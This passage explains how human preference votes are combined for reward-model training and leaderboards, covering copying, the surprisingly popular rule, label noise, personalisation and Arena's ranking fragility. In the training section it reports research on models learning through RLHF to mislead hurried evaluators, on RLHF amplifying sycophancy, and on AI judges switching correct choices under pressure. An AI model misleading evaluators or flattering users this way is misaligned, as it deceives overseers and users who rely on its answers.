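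The developer can instead weight each vote by what the rater had seen. Suppose the screen shows B ahead, half of the raters copy the leading answer, and the rest judge for themselves and are right 60% of the time. A rater then votes for B with probability 0.8 if B is better and 0.7 if A is better. The ratio is 8 to 7, so a vote for B is only weak evidence that B is better. A rater votes for A with probability 0.3 if A is better and 0.2 if B is better. That ratio is 3 to 2, the same as for a blind vote. On the logarithmic scale used for weights, a vote for the leader counts about a third as much as a vote against it.

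Suppose that 80 raters see B in the lead, and 52 vote for B and 28 for A. The majority verdict is B. The corrected verdict depends on how many raters the developer thinks are copying:

| Assumed share of raters who copy | Estimated share who would choose B blind | Better answer after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | B, with probability 93% |
| 30% | 50% | A, with probability 53% |
| 50% | 30% | A, with probability 99% |

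The middle column comes from solving the earlier copying equation for the leader's blind share, which gives (e − c)/(1 − c), where e is the leader's share among exposed raters and c is the share who copy. A test on one pair with a hundred raters in each group is too imprecise to decide between A and B here, so a developer correcting votes this way should estimate the copying rate from many pairs together. If everybody copies, the formula divides zero by zero, because the votes contain no information to recover.

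Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, built a more detailed model for websites where people vote answers up or down. In their model, the probability of an up-vote is

$$P(\text{up-vote}) = \sigma\!\left(q + \lambda R + \nu L + \frac{\beta}{1+D}\right)$$

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Here q is the answer's quality, R the visible share of up-votes, L the answer's relative length and D its position on the page, with 1 at the top. The coefficients λ, ν and β measure how strongly voters respond to each. For example, if λ were 2, an answer that readers would up-vote half the time when it showed 50% approval would get up-votes 69% of the time when it showed 90%. After fitting the model, the researchers average its predictions over different counts and positions, so that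 an answer no longer benefits from its own early votes. An earlier method, the Chinese Voting Process, also weighted votes by their context, but it couldn't correct for copying and position at the same time.

A good answer tends to have a high visible share because it is good, so its quality is hard to separate from copying. To separate the two, the model relies on the same answer getting votes at different times, with different counts on display. It also assumes that nothing outside the model affects both what voters see and how they vote. In tests on partly artificial data, where the researchers set the quality of each answer themselves, the method recovered that quality well. On real data from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, its rankings matched the mood of users' comments and the judgements of GPT-4o, an AI model, better than the sites' own rankings did. But GPT-4o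 may share some of the voters' biases, so the tests on real data are weaker evidence than the tests with known quality.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that can find the right answer even when most raters vote for the wrong one. Each rater votes and predicts what share of the other raters will choose each answer. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than the raters predicted.

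Suppose a user asks for the capital of Pennsylvania. Answer A correctly says Harrisburg, and answer B says Philadelphia, a much larger city. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) gives probabilities that fit this case. Each rater notices something in favour of B with probability 0.8 if B is right and 0.7 if A is right, because a famous city seems a likely capital either way. Raters initially think A and B are equally likely to be right.

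A rater who notices something in favour of B puts the chance that B is right at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or 53%, and votes for B. A rater who notices something in favour of A puts the chance that B is right at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 40%, and votes for A. Since A is right, about 70% of raters notice something in favour of B and vote for it, so the majority vote is wrong.

Raters who vote for B expect B to get 0.53 × 80% + 0.47 × 70%, or about 75% of the votes. Raters who vote for A expect B to get 74%, so the average prediction is about 75% for B and 25% for A. The actual result is 70% for B and 30% for A, so A is the surprisingly popular answer. If B had been right, it would have received 80% of the votes, more than the raters predicted, and the rule would have picked B.

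The rule works here because even the raters who are wrong allow that many people may know better. But the difference between the predicted and actual shares is small, so with a hundred raters, chance variation in the votes would still make the rule give the wrong answer about one time in seven.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy proved that the rule finds the right answer under conditions that McCoy and Prelec restate. For a choice between two answers, they are:

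- There are very many raters, and they receive their private information independently.
- Each rater votes for the answer they think more likely and reasons correctly about the evidence.
- All raters have the same expectations beforehand and know how common each kind of private information would be if A were right and if B were right.
- Information that favours an answer is more common when that answer is right than when it is wrong.

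The last condition is weaker than the assumption behind Condorcet's theorem, because it doesn't require most raters to have information that favours the right answer. But someone in the crowd must have useful information. If nobody knows anything about Pennsylvania, the votes will look the same whichever city is the capital. The rule is also unsuitable for matters of taste.

Real raters don't know these probabilities, but their own views influence their predictions. In an experiment that McCoy and Prelec describe, researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". About half said yes, and they predicted that 61% of other students would agree too. Those who said no predicted that 30% would. If raters enter 50% without thinking about the prediction, the rule picks the majority's answer.

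If raters see that B has 70% of the votes, they will predict 70%, and neither answer will be surprisingly popular. An early count can even reverse the verdict. If the first ten votes split six to four for B, raters who see this may predict that B will get 60%, so a final share of 70% makes B look surprisingly popular. Copying makes this worse by adding votes to the leading answer. A developer using the rule should ask for both the vote and the prediction before showing any count.

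### Using predictions with more than two answers

The surprisingly popular rule compares two answers and becomes more complicated when raters have to make predictions about three or four. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2026) proposes an alternative, population-mean-based aggregation, which can handle any fixed number of answers. This method also requires some raters to say how likely they think each answer is.

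Their method for two answers works on the Pennsylvania example. Let x be the share of votes that B would get if B were right, and y the share it would get if A were right. A rater who puts B's chances at 53.3% predicts that B will get 75.3% of the votes, and a rater who puts them at 40% predicts 74%. This gives two equations:

$$0.533x + 0.467y = 0.753, \qquad 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.74$$

The solution is x = 0.8 and y = 0.7. B actually gets 70% of the votes, which matches y, so A must be right. In theory, the developer needs beliefs and predictions from only two raters who disagree, and plain votes from everyone else. Real people give imprecise answers, so the researchers ask many people and fit the equations by regression. The method still works if raters misjudge what others think, as long as the average misjudgements are small compared with the difference between x and y.

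The method assumes that most raters' private information is nearly independent. Chen and colleagues say this would be unreasonable if everyone relied on the same few news sources. For the version that uses plain votes, they also assume "No Herding", which means that each answer has at least some fixed chance of being the one any given rater prefers. An information cascade breaks both assumptions.

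Chen and colleagues tested the method on 199 participants at the National University of Singapore. Each participant saw ten of 20 digital artworks. For each artwork, they assigned probabilities to four price ranges, then predicted the average probabilities the other participants would assign. The method chose the correct range for five of the 20 artworks, while choosing the range with the highest average probability was correct for three. The method's average error was 1.25 ranges, compared with 1.50 for averaging. The difference in error was statistically significant on one test (p = 0.048) but not on another (p = 0.094).

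To compare the new method with the surprisingly popular rule, the researchers grouped the four price ranges into low and high. The new method was right on 12 of the 20 artworks and the surprisingly popular rule on 10, the number expected by chance. The difference between the two methods was not significant.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tested the surprisingly popular rule on answers from AI models and found that it did worse than majority vote. The predictions in that test came from the estimated probability of one model's answer given another's, so the result may not apply to people who make their own predictions. McCoy and Prelec's statistical model, which uses the same two questions but allows for errors in the predictions, performed well on data from seven studies in areas such as art prices and skin lesions. None of these tests asked people to compare two AI answers. *SP-Rank* (2026),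 a dataset of ranked preferences with secondary information, could support further tests. For now, predictions are worth collecting in a pilot study on questions where a developer suspects the majority is wrong, with experts checking the result.

### When graded ratings repay a better rule

Developers often reduce graded ratings to a plain choice before training. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) measured how useful the lost detail could be. They had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand use an 11-point scale to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings. The researchers used ratings from up to 20 of the workers to predict how the other 19 had answered.

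Researchers compared an average of the ratings, adjusted toward typical past results, with a neural network that had learned from earlier questions how each worker's ratings related to everyone else's. To match the average of 18 workers, the network needed about 17 workers when ratings were yes or no, but only about ten (44% fewer) on a five-point scale. On an 11-point scale, it needed about 54% fewer workers.

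The network can learn, for example, that one worker is usually harsh, so a mildly negative rating from that person suggests that most other people's ratings will be positive. The average estimates the share of people who gave a score of 2 or less using only whether each worker's rating was in that range. Yes-or-no votes contain no further detail, so a more elaborate rule can improve little on the average.

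The saving on a five-point scale was smaller, at about 29%, when the researchers judged the predictions only on the coarser choices that developers use to train reward models. They calculate that for 10,000 questions, averaging 20 ratings per question takes 200,000 ratings, while the network takes 160,000. The network's total includes 14 ratings per question, plus 20 extra ratings on each of the 1,000 questions used to train it. On these figures, the six ratings saved per question outweigh the 20,000 extra training ratings only if the project has more than about 3,300 questions.

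The calculation assumes that the same raters answer every question, which isn't practical for 10,000 questions. The questions concerned people's own attitudes rather than the quality of AI answers. The researchers made the yes-or-no ratings by converting the 11-point ones. Their network predicts what other raters will say, so it can estimate a population's preferences with fewer people, but it will reproduce any factual mistake those people share.

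### Matching the rule to the votes

A developer can choose a rule based on what raters saw before voting and what else the project recorded. Whichever row of this table applies, questions of fact also require some pairs with known answers to check for misconceptions that raters share.

| How the developer collected the votes | Suitable rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, with few votes per rater or raters of similar skill | Majority vote | Enough raters who are right more than half the time |
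| Blind, with the same raters on many pairs and large differences in skill | Dawid–Skene, or the spectral method if every rater judged every pair | Independent errors |
| Blind, then again after seeing a count | The same rules, applied to the blind votes only | A record of both votes |
| Partly blind and partly after seeing a count | Blind votes only, or a copying model if there are too few of them | A record of what each rater saw, and a precise estimate of the copying rate |
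| After a running tally, with no blind group | A copying model if the count varied enough; otherwise, new blind votes | The order of the votes and the count at each one |
| Blind, with a prediction of how others will vote | Majority vote, with the surprisingly popular rule as a check | Many raters, and predictions made before they see any count |
| Blind ratings on a scale of five or more points, to measure preferences | An average, or a learned rule in projects with thousands of questions | For the learned rule, extra ratings on a training sample |

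## Training a reward model on the combined votes

Copying changes the scores a reward model learns. In the two-answer example, the Bradley–Terry gap is about 0.41 when raters vote blind. If three-quarters of raters copy a tally that shows A ahead, A's share of the votes rises to 90% and the fitted gap to about 2.20. The answers haven't changed, but the extra reward the language model gets in training for writing A instead of B is now more than five times as large.

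### What an inflated gap does in training

Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and penalty, it multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(gap/β). For a model that was equally likely to write either answer at first, this gives:

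| Penalty strength β | Chance of writing A, gap of 0.41 | Chance of writing A, gap of 2.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

When the penalty is weak, the model nearly always writes A whether or not raters copied. An inflated gap then matters most when one quality competes with another. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of terms for confident tone and correctness. Blind raters prefer the confident answer 60% of the time and the correct one 80% of the time, so the terms are 0.41 and 1.39, and a hesitant correct answer beats a confident wrong one. If copying raises the preference for confidence to 90%, its term becomes 2.20 and the confident wrong answer wins.

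If raters copied at the same rate on both qualities, the share for correctness would rise to 95% and its term to 2.94, so the correct answer would still win. It could lose if copying were uneven, which is likely when raters copy more on harder comparisons, as Toyokawa and colleagues' players did.

A reward model learns from many pairs, so some errors cancel out. Suppose it trains on thousands of pairs in which the better answer has the same recognisable advantage, and each pair has its own cascade that gives the leader 90% of the votes. The better answer leads on 69% of pairs, so its average share is about 65% and the learned gap is 0.63. Errors caused by a bias that raters share don't cancel out. With the mistaken shared expectation described earlier, the better answer leads on only 47% of pairs and its average share falls to 48%, so the reward model learns a slight preference for the worse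 kind of answer.

### Single votes, vote shares and majority labels

A developer can train on one vote per pair, on the share of votes for each answer, or on a single label for the majority's choice. Over many pairs like the two-answer example, the labels have these effects:

| Training label | Gap learned from blind votes | Effect of a visible count |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair | 0.41 | None, since there are no earlier votes on the pair |
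| Vote share | 0.41 | The gap follows the inflated share |
| Majority of 5 votes | 0.77 | None, unless copying changes the winner |
| Majority of 101 votes | 3.9 | None, unless copying changes the winner |

Majority labels exaggerate the gap even when raters don't copy each other, because they record a 60–40 split as a clear win. This suits questions of fact but not questions of taste. Single votes are unreliable, but collecting only one per pair lets a developer use 10,100 votes to label 10,100 pairs instead of 100.

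When there are more than two answers, the choice of label can also change which one comes first. Suppose blind raters prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, each by 60% to 40%. A comes first under any of these rules. Now suppose copying raises B's share against C to 90%. The majority choice in each pair stays the same, but fitting the formula to the vote shares gives scores of 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. B now comes first, although most raters prefer A to B.

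*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains this result with voting theory. If every pair gets the same number of votes, a reward model trained on vote shares ranks answers by Borda count, which adds up each answer's shares against the others. Here B has 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 and A has 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. A reward model trained on majority labels instead ranks answers by how many others they beat, which is called the Copeland rule. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none.

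Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF avoids the problem because developers usually collect only one vote per pair of answers, and training on a single vote is the same as training on the majority label. They prove that if one answer wins all its recorded comparisons, the reward model gives it the highest score. But the recorded votes may be wrong. If there are three answers and each vote is independent and correct 60% of the time, the best answer wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of single votes largely incidental, and recommend that developers who collect several votes per pair train on the majority label.

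Developers can also train on graded preferences instead of binary votes. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that grades such as "slightly better" produced better reward models than binary votes, and that including some ties helped. The method assumes that the grades are unbiased on average, so it can't remove the effect of a tally that pushes every grade toward the leader.

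### Swapped choices and swapped labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly raters hold the preferences they report. Fifty people recruited on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After some choices, Wu showed the rater a new page with only the chosen answer and asked them to justify choosing it. For four of the pairs, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that identified it as the rater's choice.

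Raters objected to only 18 of 200 swaps (9%). One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

Raters who stayed silent may still have preferred their original choice. In 34.5% of cases, the justification described the answer the rater had originally chosen, in 21% it described the swapped one, and in 35.5% it was too vague to classify. Nine participants who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The page also hid the other answer, while many rating platforms keep both on screen. The 91% is therefore a poor guide to how many labels in ordinary data are wrong, but it does suggest that asking raters to confirm their recorded votes would catch few errors.

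Replacing people with AI judges brings a different weakness, because the models sometimes accept a false claim about which answer they chose. Wu had fifteen language models choose between answers and explain their choices. When the next message calmly attributed the opposite choice to them, nine models accepted the mistake no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Most could check their own explanation, which was still in the conversation. When Wu removed the explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every mistake.

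When the message instead stated the model's choice correctly, said the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. That figure covers thirteen of the fifteen models because a coding error spoiled this condition for the other two. A developer who shows AI judges other votes should therefore test whether they copy them, although Wu tested one person's stated opinion, not a tally of votes. The fifteen models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer ones may behave differently.

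Wu then measured how bad labels affect a reward model. The same Anthropic dataset has 160,800 training pairs. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to half of them at random, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The average score gap on test pairs halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the preferred answer scores higher, changed much less. For the smaller model, the results were:

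| Labels swapped at random | Fall in pairwise accuracy | Test pairs on which the preference reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, swapped labels shrink the reward gap between two answers before they lower pairwise accuracy. Swapping a share s of the labels changes a vote share p to p + s(1 − 2p), which is closer to 50% but stays on the same side of it as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped. A 90% vote share loses half its reward gap when 19% of labels are swapped, and a 60% share when 25% are. The preferred answer stays ahead in both cases, so pairwise accuracy doesn't change, because it depends only on which answer is ahead.

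If every gap shrank by the same factor, a developer could compensate with a weaker penalty, but Wu's next test showed that the ranking suffered too. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. Wu judged the picks with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. Picking with that same model improved the judged score by 0.335, while picking with a model trained on 50% swapped labels did no better than choosing at random. Yet each reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen apparent progress even with the 50% model.

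The effect of label errors also depended on which pairs were mislabeled. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model's preference reversed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the pairs with the largest gaps. Copying is also most likely to determine which option wins on these close pairs.

Randomly swapped votes shrink the reward gap between two responses and copied votes widen it, but pairwise accuracy is a poor test for either effect. Gaps of 0.41 and 2.20 both predict that A wins, so both are right on 60% of blind votes. A developer can compare them by computing the training loss on new blind votes. A gap of 2.20 gives a loss of 0.984, worse than the 0.693 from a reward model that scores both responses equally.

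### Why rater accuracy changes during training

The 60% in the two-answer example describes particular raters judging particular answers, and it could change if either did. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that a label may reflect the rater's state as well as the answers, particularly when the work is stressful or distressing for long periods. If many raters work under the same conditions, they could develop a shared bias.

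Training also changes the mix of errors in the system's answers. Suppose a system makes 100 obvious errors, of which raters catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 30%. Raters catch 60% overall. If training eliminates every error they caught, 10 obvious and 70 subtle errors remain. At the same rates, raters would catch 30 of these 80, or about 38%. The system makes far fewer errors and the raters are as careful as before, but they catch a smaller share because most of the remaining errors are the kind they tend to miss.

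A system might also learn to make its errors harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this on a reading test and on programming problems. After training, the models were no better at either task, but the rate at which people with limited time accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading test and 18.3% on the programming problems.

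For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models with a perfect reward that counted only correct answers. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading test, the explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators said they were unsure. Wen and colleagues concluded that the imperfect reward had taught the original models to exploit human weaknesses.

Later work has weakened that evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected and reran only one of the experiments, and found no support for the original claim. They also say the programming experiment rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, rather than for human approval. They still accept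 that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The 2024 result is therefore weak evidence about how often models learn to mislead people or how large the effect is.

The training formula can amplify a small bias among raters. Suppose raters prefer an answer that wrongly agrees with the user over one that rightly corrects them, by 55% to 45%. The difference in reward is only 0.20, but with β at 0.1, a model that started out agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 88% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Wu, Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia, 2026) shows that RLHF can mechanically increase this kind of flattery when labels contain rater bias.

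### When raters learn from a system trained on earlier raters

Raters' votes can depend on earlier votes even when the raters never see a vote count. For example, if a chatbot learned a wrong date from one group of raters and a second group uses it to look up that date, the second group's blind votes will partly repeat the first group's error.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model such a loop. Each person starts with one independent, imperfect estimate of a quantity. In every period, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates around them and the output of an AI system. The system updates too. Its new output is

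$$a_{t+1} = \rho\,a_t + (1-\rho)\,m_t$$

where m is a weighted average of people's current estimates and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on its previous output. A low ρ means fast updating. Everyone eventually agrees, and Acemoglu and colleagues compare the agreed estimate with the plain average of the original ones, which is the best use of the available information.

They then divide people into a majority and a minority who listen mainly to their own group. Suppose the majority is twice as large, and any two people in the same group are ten times as likely to be connected as two people in different groups. The majority's original estimates should have 67% of the influence on the final answer, but without AI they have 78%. Now add a system that gives the majority its fair two-thirds weight in training, and let those who rely on it give it half the weight in their updates. The majority's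 influence becomes:

| Who relies on the AI system | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 69% | 67% |
| Only the minority | 86% | 70% |
| Only the majority | 56% | 66% |

With fast updating, the result depends heavily on who uses the system. If only the minority uses it, it mainly exposes them to the majority's views, and the outcome is worse than with no AI. Giving the minority more weight in training would lower the 86% but also push the 56% further below 67%. With slow updating, the same training weights work well in every row, because the system's output still consists mostly of estimates people formed before it could influence them.

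Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this. They look for training weights that improve on having no AI across a range of segregation levels and usage patterns, since a developer rarely knows these exactly. Essentially no weights succeed when ρ is below some threshold, but a range of weights does when ρ is above it. The proof requires the range of segregation levels to include highly segregated populations.

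They also find that the system always does harm when the majority is π times as large as the minority, both rely on the system equally, and the majority's training weight exceeds π²/(π² + 1). For a majority twice as large as the minority, that threshold is 80%. When people rely on the system only a little, putting more weight on the minority helps at moderate levels of segregation but does harm at low and very high ones.

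Their remedy is a separate system for each topic. In this version of the model, each group has information about only one of the two topics, and uninformed people start with an estimate of zero. If the right answer to both topics is 100, the groups in the example above would settle on 78 for the majority's topic and 22 for the minority's, because uninformed people pull the average down. A local system learns about each topic only from the informed group. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local systems improve the result on every topic, and that replacing them with one global system worsens the result on at least one. The proof assumes that each group relies on its own topic's system more than the other group does.

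This theory describes people who average estimates, and nobody has tested it on preference raters, but it does support some inexpensive precautions. A developer can keep the original blind votes and include them each time it retrains the reward model, so that newer votes don't displace them. It can also record whether raters consulted an AI system before voting, and train separate reward models for subjects such as medicine, using votes from people who know the subject.

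### When raters disagree about values

If raters disagree because they want different things, the developer has to decide how to treat the minority. Voting theory describes the options. Suppose 50% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 10% rank them A, C, B, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B and C by 60% to 40% each, and B beats C by 90% to 10%, the same vote shares as in the copying example.

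The Copeland rule picks A because a majority prefers it to each alternative. Training on vote shares picks B. Picking B was a mistake in the copying example, but it is defensible here because 40% of people like A least and only 10% like B least. Even with the same vote shares, then, B can be a reasonable compromise or an error, depending on whether the votes were independent.

Sometimes no answer beats all the others. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these results, and the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score. Xiao and colleagues argue that a language model doesn't need to pick one winner, because it can vary its answers. If 60% of people prefer A to B, it could write A 60% of the time. This treats the minority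 more fairly on matters of taste, but on a question of fact where A is correct, the model would give the wrong answer 40% of the time.

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models should give different people different answers, because averaging preferences serves an imaginary typical user. The problem grows with the number of things people disagree about. If 60% of users prefer direct answers, 60% prefer short ones and 60% prefer informal ones, all independently, a system that follows the majority on each fully suits only 22% of users. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks.

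Gârbacea acknowledges that personalisation has drawbacks. A system that knows a user's weaknesses can manipulate them, and one that always confirms a user's views can trap them in those views. A system that behaves differently for everyone is also harder to audit. Gârbacea proposes personalising style, tone and length, applying safeguards to value-laden topics, and keeping factual accuracy and safety the same for all users. Limiting personalisation in this way also matters for accuracy, because a personalised model relies on one person's votes. If that person is right 60% of the time, there are no other raters' votes to correct the 40% they get wrong.

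Simple averaging is still a reasonable default. It needs little data per person, gives everyone a system that meets the same standard, and can favour compromises that few people dislike. Xiao and colleagues also show that when preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted scores reproduce the vote shares exactly, so the reward model preserves the size of the minority. However, they find that RLHF fails a further test of fairness between groups. A developer should at least check how each group of users rates the trained system, since the overall average can be good even when the system serves one group badly.

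### Whose preferences count when agents observe one another

A developer may end up with an aggregation rule without choosing one. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, studies agents, such as AI models at different institutions, that each train on their own preference data while observing other agents. The agents don't share data or agree on a voting rule, but who observes whom determines how much each agent's preferences count.

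In every round, an agent shifts toward answers preferred in its own data while staying close to an anchor. The anchor can be a fixed earlier version of the agent or an average of the agents it observes. The agent also compares answers against either a fixed standard or the other agents' current answers.

Vojnović gives an example with a central agent and two outer agents. Each outer agent gives 20% of its attention to the centre and 80% to itself. The centre gives 30% to each outer agent and 40% to itself. An agent's long-run influence is the share of time a walker would spend there if it chose each step at random, with probabilities equal to the current agent's attention shares. The centre's influence is 25%, and each outer agent's is 37.5%.

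The centre strongly prefers answer X, scoring it 6 and answer Y 0. The outer agents mildly prefer Y, scoring it 1 and X 0. (A third answer never wins.) The result depends on the anchor and the standard:

| Anchor | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Each agent follows its own preferences |
| Average of observed agents | Fixed | All settle on X |
| Fixed | Observed agents' answers | Lasting disagreement |
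| Average of observed agents | Observed agents' answers | All settle on Y |

With a shared anchor and a fixed standard, the size of the scores matters. The centre has 25% of the influence and the others have 75%, so X gets 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, Y gets 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, and X wins. When the standard is the other agents' answers, only the chance of winning a comparison matters, and that can't exceed 100%. The centre prefers X almost every time, about 50 points above an even split, which contributes 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 points. The others prefer Y 73% of the time, 23 points above even, which contributes 0.75 × 23 ≈ 17 points, so Y wins.

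A small change in attention can reverse this last result. If the centre gave each outer agent 20% of its attention instead of 30%, all three would have equal influence. X would then have 16.6 points to Y's 15.4, although nobody's preferences had changed.

The outcome changes again if the centre stops observing the others and never updates. Each outer agent gives the centre one-fifth of its attention, so it ends up with the centre's preference plus five times its own. The centre favours X by 6 and each outer agent favours Y by 1, which leaves a lead of 6 − 5 × 1 = 1 for X. Both outer agents end up giving X 71% of the time and Y 26%, although they prefer Y themselves.

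The agents in Vojnović's model have preferences but no right answer to find, so the model doesn't cover whether they become more accurate. The work is also mostly theoretical, with one experiment in which three language models settled on the predicted answer. But its formula for influence shows how much damage one flawed agent can do. A central agent that receives twice as much attention from each follower as it gives to all of them together has two-thirds of the influence, however many followers it has. Adding more agents won't dilute its errors, but a developer who knows the attention weights can calculate its influence before training starts and reduce it.

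## Ranking AI systems by crowd votes

A public ranking gives each AI system one score, based on thousands of votes on its answers to different prompts. Random mistakes largely cancel out across that many votes. But the leading systems often score so closely that a small bias shared by voters can decide which one comes first.

### How votes become a ranking

Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula with one score per system. The formula has no place for ties, so the site counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss, as Huang, Shen and colleagues explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). It then rescales the scores so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, as Chiang and colleagues did. On that scale, the chance that a voter prefers system X to system Y is

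$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_X - s_Y)/400}}$$

A system that wins 60% of its votes against another is about 70 points ahead. The lead at the top can be much smaller. On 5 February 2026, Google's gemini-3-pro had 1487 points and xAI's grok-4.1-thinking had 1475, according to the forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2026). With that 12-point gap, the formula predicts that voters prefer gemini-3-pro 51.7% of the time.

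The site also publishes a confidence interval for each score. It used to calculate these by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the votes and refitting the scores each time. In July 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced a faster formula (LMArena was then Arena's name). Since November 2025, Arena has also shown a rank spread, from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. A system's best rank counts only the rivals whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst rank counts every rival whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. With invented intervals, this gives:

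| System | Score | Interval | Rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1487 | 1481–1493 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Y | 1475 | 1468–1482 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Z | 1470 | 1465–1475 | 3 | 2–3 |

Arena treats two systems as tied if their rank spreads overlap, so it treats X and Z as tied even though their intervals don't overlap.

### When a small bias changes the order

The size of the gap between two scores matters in training, but people reading a ranking mostly look at the order. If raters copying each other raised X's share of votes against Y from 60% to 90%, X's score would be far too high, but X would still be ahead of Y.

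A much smaller bias can do more harm when two systems are close. Suppose voters prefer X 51.7% of the time, but 4% of them start choosing Y every time because they like its friendlier tone. X's share falls to 49.7% and Y takes the lead. If X had started at 60%, about 17% of voters would have had to switch this way to erase its lead. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because the confidence interval narrows around the biased share. After about 80,000 direct comparisons, Y's false lead would be statistically significant.

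Random votes can change a ranking when votes are limited, even though they don't favour either system. Huang and colleagues cite a case study by Wenting Zhao, Alexander Rush and Tanya Goyal in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

LMArena adjusts some of its rankings for the style of the answers. This adjustment can correct for a measured bias, such as a preference for long answers, but not for voters' failure to notice factual errors.

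Developers can also tune a system to voters' tastes. In April 2025, Arena said that a version of Llama 4 on its site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena changed its policies and said Meta should have made the customization clearer. In October 2026, Arena reported using five million of its own votes, along with written criteria, to train an image generator, which rose to second place in its live ranking. That may be a fair result for images, where much of the aim is to please people, but for factual questions the same method could raise a system's rank without making its answers more accurate.

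Choosing which version to publish can also inflate a score. Huang and colleagues cite research by Shivalika Singh and others that found large developers could test several versions privately and report only the best. Arena's operators disputed the study's accusations, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. If a developer tested ten equally good versions, each scored with a standard error of five points, and kept the highest score, that score would be about eight points too high on average.

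### How few votes can decide first place

Huang and colleagues wanted to know how many votes they would have to delete to change the top system in a ranking. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two systems, deleted the most influential votes and refitted all the scores. The refit confirms every change they report, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes that would also have changed the order.

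In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, deleting two was enough. Both were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker models. One voter had asked how to make Python classes that people could install, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. Without these losses, GPT-4-0125-preview overtook GPT-4-1106-preview. (The paper gives the original order both ways, but deleting a model's losses can only help it.)

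Losses to weak opponents lower a system's score more because unexpected results have a larger effect on the Bradley–Terry fit. If a system loses when the formula gave it a 95% chance of winning, that vote pulls its score down almost twice as hard as a loss to an equal opponent.

When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it rated the losing answer clearly better in both cases. The Decoder quotes Tamara Broderick, the study's senior researcher, as saying that the voters might have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention. But the method finds only votes that hurt one model. Other voters may have made similar mistakes in that model's favour, so deleting every careless vote might not change the ranking.

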